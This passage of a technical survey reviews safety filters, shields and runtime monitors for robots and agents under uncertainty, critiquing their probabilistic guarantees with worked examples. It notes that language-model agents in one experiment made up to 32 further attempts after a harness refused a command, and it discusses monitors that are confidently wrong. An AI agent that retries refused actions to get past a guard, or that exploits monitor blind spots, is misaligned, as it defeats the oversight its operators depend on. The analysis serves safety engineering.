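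The bound is hard to choose. The guarantee is void if the real error ever exceeds the bound, and no finite bound can rule this out when errors are normally distributed. A very large bound, however, may leave the robot no room to move.

A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues, 2023) uses such constraints to extend the central drone filter of Vinod and colleagues to noisy motion and measurements. The designer sets separate risk limits for colliding with each obstacle, for collisions between each pair of drones, and for leaving the workspace. The designer can divide a limit for a whole planned trajectory equally among its steps.

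A 1% limit on collision risk, divided equally over 20 steps, allows 0.05% per step. If each drone's position has a standard deviation of 5 cm along the line between two drones, the error in their gap has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. The drones then need an extra 23 cm between them to keep the collision risk to 0.05%. Six drones form 15 pairs, so a 1% limit for each pair guarantees only that the risk for the whole team is at most 15%. The filter also assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed noise of known size.

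### Learning how uncertain the model is

When nobody knows the size of the errors in advance, a filter can estimate it from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a prediction and a standard deviation, which is usually small near the data and larger elsewhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to build a shield for a single agent with unknown dynamics.

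Like model predictive shielding, the shield checks at each step whether a backup controller could take over after the proposed action. Because each prediction starts from an uncertain state, the shield calculates an ellipsoid of likely states for every step ahead. It passes the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the permitted region and the last also lies within a set in which the backup controller can keep the system.

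The designer chooses a risk per step, and the union bound then bounds the risk for the whole run. In a simulation of a hopping robot, a risk of one in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps guarantees a safety probability of at least 90%.

A shield could instead estimate the risk by simulating many possible futures. According to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli quote, verifying a risk of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated runs per check, and verifying a risk of one in a million would take 4.6 million. With the Gaussian process, going from one in 10,000 to one in a million only widens the margin from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations.

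This needs only a small margin because the method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution even for very rare events, about which there are hardly any data. If the standard deviation were known but the shape of the distribution were not, a risk of one in a million could require a margin of 1,000 standard deviations. Goodall and Belardinelli state the assumption and report that it broadly held in most of their simulations. They also assume smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model, and a backup controller with a verified safe set.

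The printed formula also appears to make the ellipsoids too small when the state has more than one variable. With two variables, a normal distribution puts about 0.1% of cases outside an ellipsoid of 3.7 standard deviations, which is ten times the permitted risk. The real risk can be lower because a state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, but guaranteeing the stated bound would require larger ellipsoids.

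In tests on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each, there were no violations at the end of training, though there were some earlier, while the model was still poorly calibrated. The table compares the shield with CPO and Lagrangian training, which limit only the average cost.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield: return / safe | CPO: return / safe | Lagrangian training: return / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
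| Mountain car | 91.3 / 100% | −30.4 / 99.5% | 73.2 / 88.4% |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 / 100% | 15.3 / 93.9% | 34.2 / 0% |
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 / 100% | 152.0 / 98.0% | 171.0 / 81.1% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 97.6% | 624 / 0% |

The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with a backup controller and a safe set that the other two methods lack. Its return on the cart-pole task is still only about a fifth of theirs.

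### Not knowing what the other agents will do

In a team, each agent's filter may also lack the other agents' proposals. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, consider agents that share their current states but choose their actions separately. Their filter replaces the average of the next safety margin h with

−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βh)],

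where E is the average over the possible dynamics and noise. The number β > 0 sets how much weight bad outcomes receive. Suppose the next margin is 2 with 99% probability and −2 with 1% probability. The average is 1.96, which looks safe. The formula gives 1.57 for β = 1 and −1.08 for β = 5, and it approaches the worst case, −2, as β grows.

The filter requires this value to be at least αh + m, where h is the current margin, α is between 0 and 1, and m is an additional reserve. Each agent looks for an action that meets the condition whatever the others do. If at least one agent finds such an action, the condition holds for the whole team. If none does, all of them stay close to a joint policy already known to be safe, and each may use an equal share of the permitted deviation. The agents do not exchange proposals in either case.

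From a starting margin h₀, the team then stays safe for K steps with a probability of at least

(1 − e^(−β(αh₀ + m))) · (1 − e^(−βm))^(K−1).

To keep the risk to 1% over 1,000 steps, βm has to be about 11.5. But the experiments set m to 0, which makes the second factor zero and leaves no guarantee beyond the first step. In one experiment, β was 1 and no state could have a margin above 5, so no choice of m could have guaranteed the 1% limit.

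These results come from simulation. In one experiment, two agents moved a mass attached to them by springs, and the filter performed almost as well as a central one. In another, two to four agents had to avoid collisions, and violations became rarer as β increased, which made the filter more cautious. The extra caution hardly affected the task for two or three agents but made it harder for four.

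These figures are averages over 10 or 20 runs, and the filter estimated the risk from only five samples at a time. Five samples miss an outcome with a 1% probability about 95% of the time, and no value of β can give weight to an outcome that isn't in the sample. Lederer and colleagues also note that the method suits only small teams, because every agent needs the full state and the search for the worst case grows quickly with team size.

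### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a limit for its next error, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. Engineers record K calibration runs, calculate the prediction error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the permitted failure rate is δ, the limit is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next error stays within this limit with probability at least 1 − δ if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

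With 500 runs and δ = 20%, the error bound is the 401st smallest prediction error. If that error is 30 cm and the predictor expects the robots to stay 50 cm apart, the guaranteed separation is 20 cm. This guarantee is an average over all runs, so the failures may all occur on foggy days, when a reliable prediction matters most.

Limiting the risk to one in a million per decision would take 999,999 calibration runs. For a 1% risk over a whole run, 99 are enough if engineers record the worst error across all agents and steps in each run. The union bound is then unnecessary, because a bound on the worst error covers every agent and step.

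Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and the real system behaves differently. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows for a limited difference between simulated and real behavior. Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal rule, and the predictive kind also estimates whether the rest of the run will comply. "Distributionally robust" means the guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance ε of the calibration data.

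One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The limit then moves up to position (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε). With 500 runs, δ = 20% and ε = 14%, this is position 471 instead of 401. If ε is as large as δ, no finite limit exists, however many runs engineers collect, because the difference could consist entirely of runs with enormous errors, and these alone would reach the permitted failure rate.

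Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones flying among 14 obstacles. One drone had to avoid the obstacles, reach its goal, and stay in contact with a ground observer, directly or through another drone. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. With five drones, ordinary conformal prediction missed its 80% target. In a simpler test that ignored contact with the observer, the robust version met the target on average. Even with ten drones, a check took less than a tenth of a second, excluding prediction time.

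This small change in speed had a large statistical effect. The estimated distance was 0.14 for five drones, 0.08 for seven and 0.145 for ten. At a distance of 0.14, the method can't guarantee a failure rate of 14% or less, let alone 1%. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the distance from runs at the new speed, which engineers would not have before deployment. They suggest treating ε as a design parameter in practice, but the guarantee then depends on choosing ε well.

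The method predicts violations but doesn't correct actions. A filter that acted on its warnings would change the runs again.

### How interventions invalidate the data

Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on runs without a filter, then add a filter that intervenes in 5% of runs and leaves the rest unchanged. The total variation distance between the old and new runs is at most 5%, so the robust method can still bound the failure rate at any level above 5%. Guaranteeing a 1% bound this way would require the filter to intervene in fewer than 1% of runs. But a false-alarm rate of 1% per step is enough to interrupt 63% of safe 100-step runs.

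The calibration runs should therefore come from the system with the filter switched on. But if engineers use those runs to choose a new threshold, the filter intervenes at different moments and they need new runs. They can avoid repeating this cycle by fixing one version of the filter, calibrating it on fresh runs, and deploying it unchanged.

When the filter blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. The records therefore show how often the filter intervened, but not how often it was right to intervene. Engineers can estimate how often it was right by using a simulator or by having experts judge a sample of blocked actions.

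The other agents may also adapt to the filter's interventions. If a delivery robot always brakes when another robot comes within 3 m, robots that learn from experience may start to cut in front of it. If close encounters become five times as frequent, a filter with the same miss rate per encounter lets through five times as many unsafe actions.

Language-model agents can react to a refusal within a single run. In Heng's experiment, agents made up to 32 further attempts after the harness refused a command. If its errors were independent, a guard that misses 1% of harmful calls would have a 28% chance of letting at least one of 33 attempts through. Lederer and colleagues' filter avoids this problem when an agent finds an action that is safe whatever the others do, because the filter then doesn't rely on their past behaviour.

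### Confidence outside the data

A model's estimated uncertainty may be low even in situations it has no data about. In a Gaussian process, this estimate depends on the length scale, the distance over which the model treats the system's behavior as similar. Suppose the model has one exact measurement and predicts the result one unit away. The standard deviation of that prediction is 80% of the maximum with a length scale of 1, but 10% with a length scale of 10.

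The model estimates the length scale from the same data. A robot that has driven only on clean, dry floors has measured similar grip everywhere, so the estimate tends to be long. When the robot reaches an oil patch, the model may predict normal grip with little uncertainty, and the shield then uses a small margin.

Groups of neural networks, like those in the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, can fail in a similar way, because networks trained on the same data may agree on a mistake. Engineers can add a check that doesn't use the model's own confidence, such as comparing the current floor, load and speed with those in the training data. Such a check can detect only differences in the features it compares.

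### The cost of caution

An overly cautious filter can keep a robot from doing its task, as happened with the hopping robot. The Gaussian-process shield intervened at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the base policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the result to the backup controller and the small safe set that they could verify for it. CPO was not a good alternative in this comparison, since it earned only 5 points more and sometimes fell.

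Uncertainty about other agents can freeze a whole team, as it did with the two robots on the track, where each had to allow for the other's worst possible move. This can happen even when there is room to pass. In a corridor 4 m wide, a robot in the middle that can move at 1 m/s in any direction could block any part of the width within three seconds. A filter that must rule out every possible collision therefore stops a robot coming the other way, although in practice both would move slightly to one side. The most cautious local shields of Yang and Yoshida had a similar effect.

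Blocking also has to cost less than the harm it prevents, and a person's judgement can make the choice easier. Suppose an action gains $10 if it is safe and loses $990 if it is not, while a reviewer can find out which for $2. If p is the probability that the action is unsafe, the expected results are:

| Response | Expected result | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 10 − 1,000p | Below 0.2% |
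| Ask the reviewer | 8 − 10p | Between 0.2% and 80% |
| Block | 0 | Above 80% |

Without the reviewer, the filter should execute the action if p is below 1% and block it otherwise. The reviewer therefore prevents some of the harm the filter would have allowed and saves many tasks the filter would have blocked.

If 2% of the team's 10,000 decisions need a review and each review takes two minutes, one person needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to complete them. Agents have to wait or do something else while their decisions are reviewed. If nobody is available when the filter returns "unknown", it still needs a safe default.

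### The Alignment Flywheel

Review helps only if the doubtful cases reach the reviewer. When a monitor is wrong but confident, its estimate of p is low and the action goes through. To address this, *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a design with two separate measures of uncertainty. Prediction uncertainty is the monitor's own estimate of how far off its safety score may be. Audit coverage uncertainty comes from outside the monitor and is high when auditors have checked few cases of the same kind.

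If either measure reaches its threshold, the filter withholds the action and sends the case for review. Otherwise, it passes or blocks the action according to the safety score. In one of the paper's examples, a patient reports dizziness after starting a new medicine, and an assistant drafts a reassuring reply. The filter withholds the reply if auditors have not checked enough replies about side effects, even if the monitor rates it as safe with high confidence.

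One could measure coverage by counting checked cases. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen cases of one kind and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the monitor is wrong in fewer than 1% of all cases of that kind. This no longer holds if the cases change, so the coverage estimate can become outdated, as the monitor can.

Auditors, who may be people or software agents, prioritize cases that the monitor rates as safe with little uncertainty, because a mistake there would go unnoticed. When they confirm a mistake, the operator makes a small, numbered update to the monitor or its thresholds without changing the base policy. The operator can reverse the update if it causes problems. The design also keeps the rules in a separate list that people can extend when they find a gap.

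In the first of two demonstrations by Malomgré and Simoens, a learned safety score wrongly rewarded 4,927 points on a three-dimensional grid. Twelve updates removed all these errors and preserved the 783 points that the score was supposed to reward. The demonstration tested only the repair of the monitor, since it involved no agent and no filtering of actions.

The second demonstration used 15 cases from a simulated patient portal, with a simple set of scoring rules in place of a trained monitor.

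| Evaluation | Allowed | Blocked | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second update | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The cases were the same in every evaluation, so the fall to zero doesn't show how the system would handle a new kind of message. Malomgré and Simoens present the demonstrations as evidence that the parts work together, not that the system is safe for patients. They leave calibrated uncertainty, the cost of human review, and attackers who adapt over time to later work.
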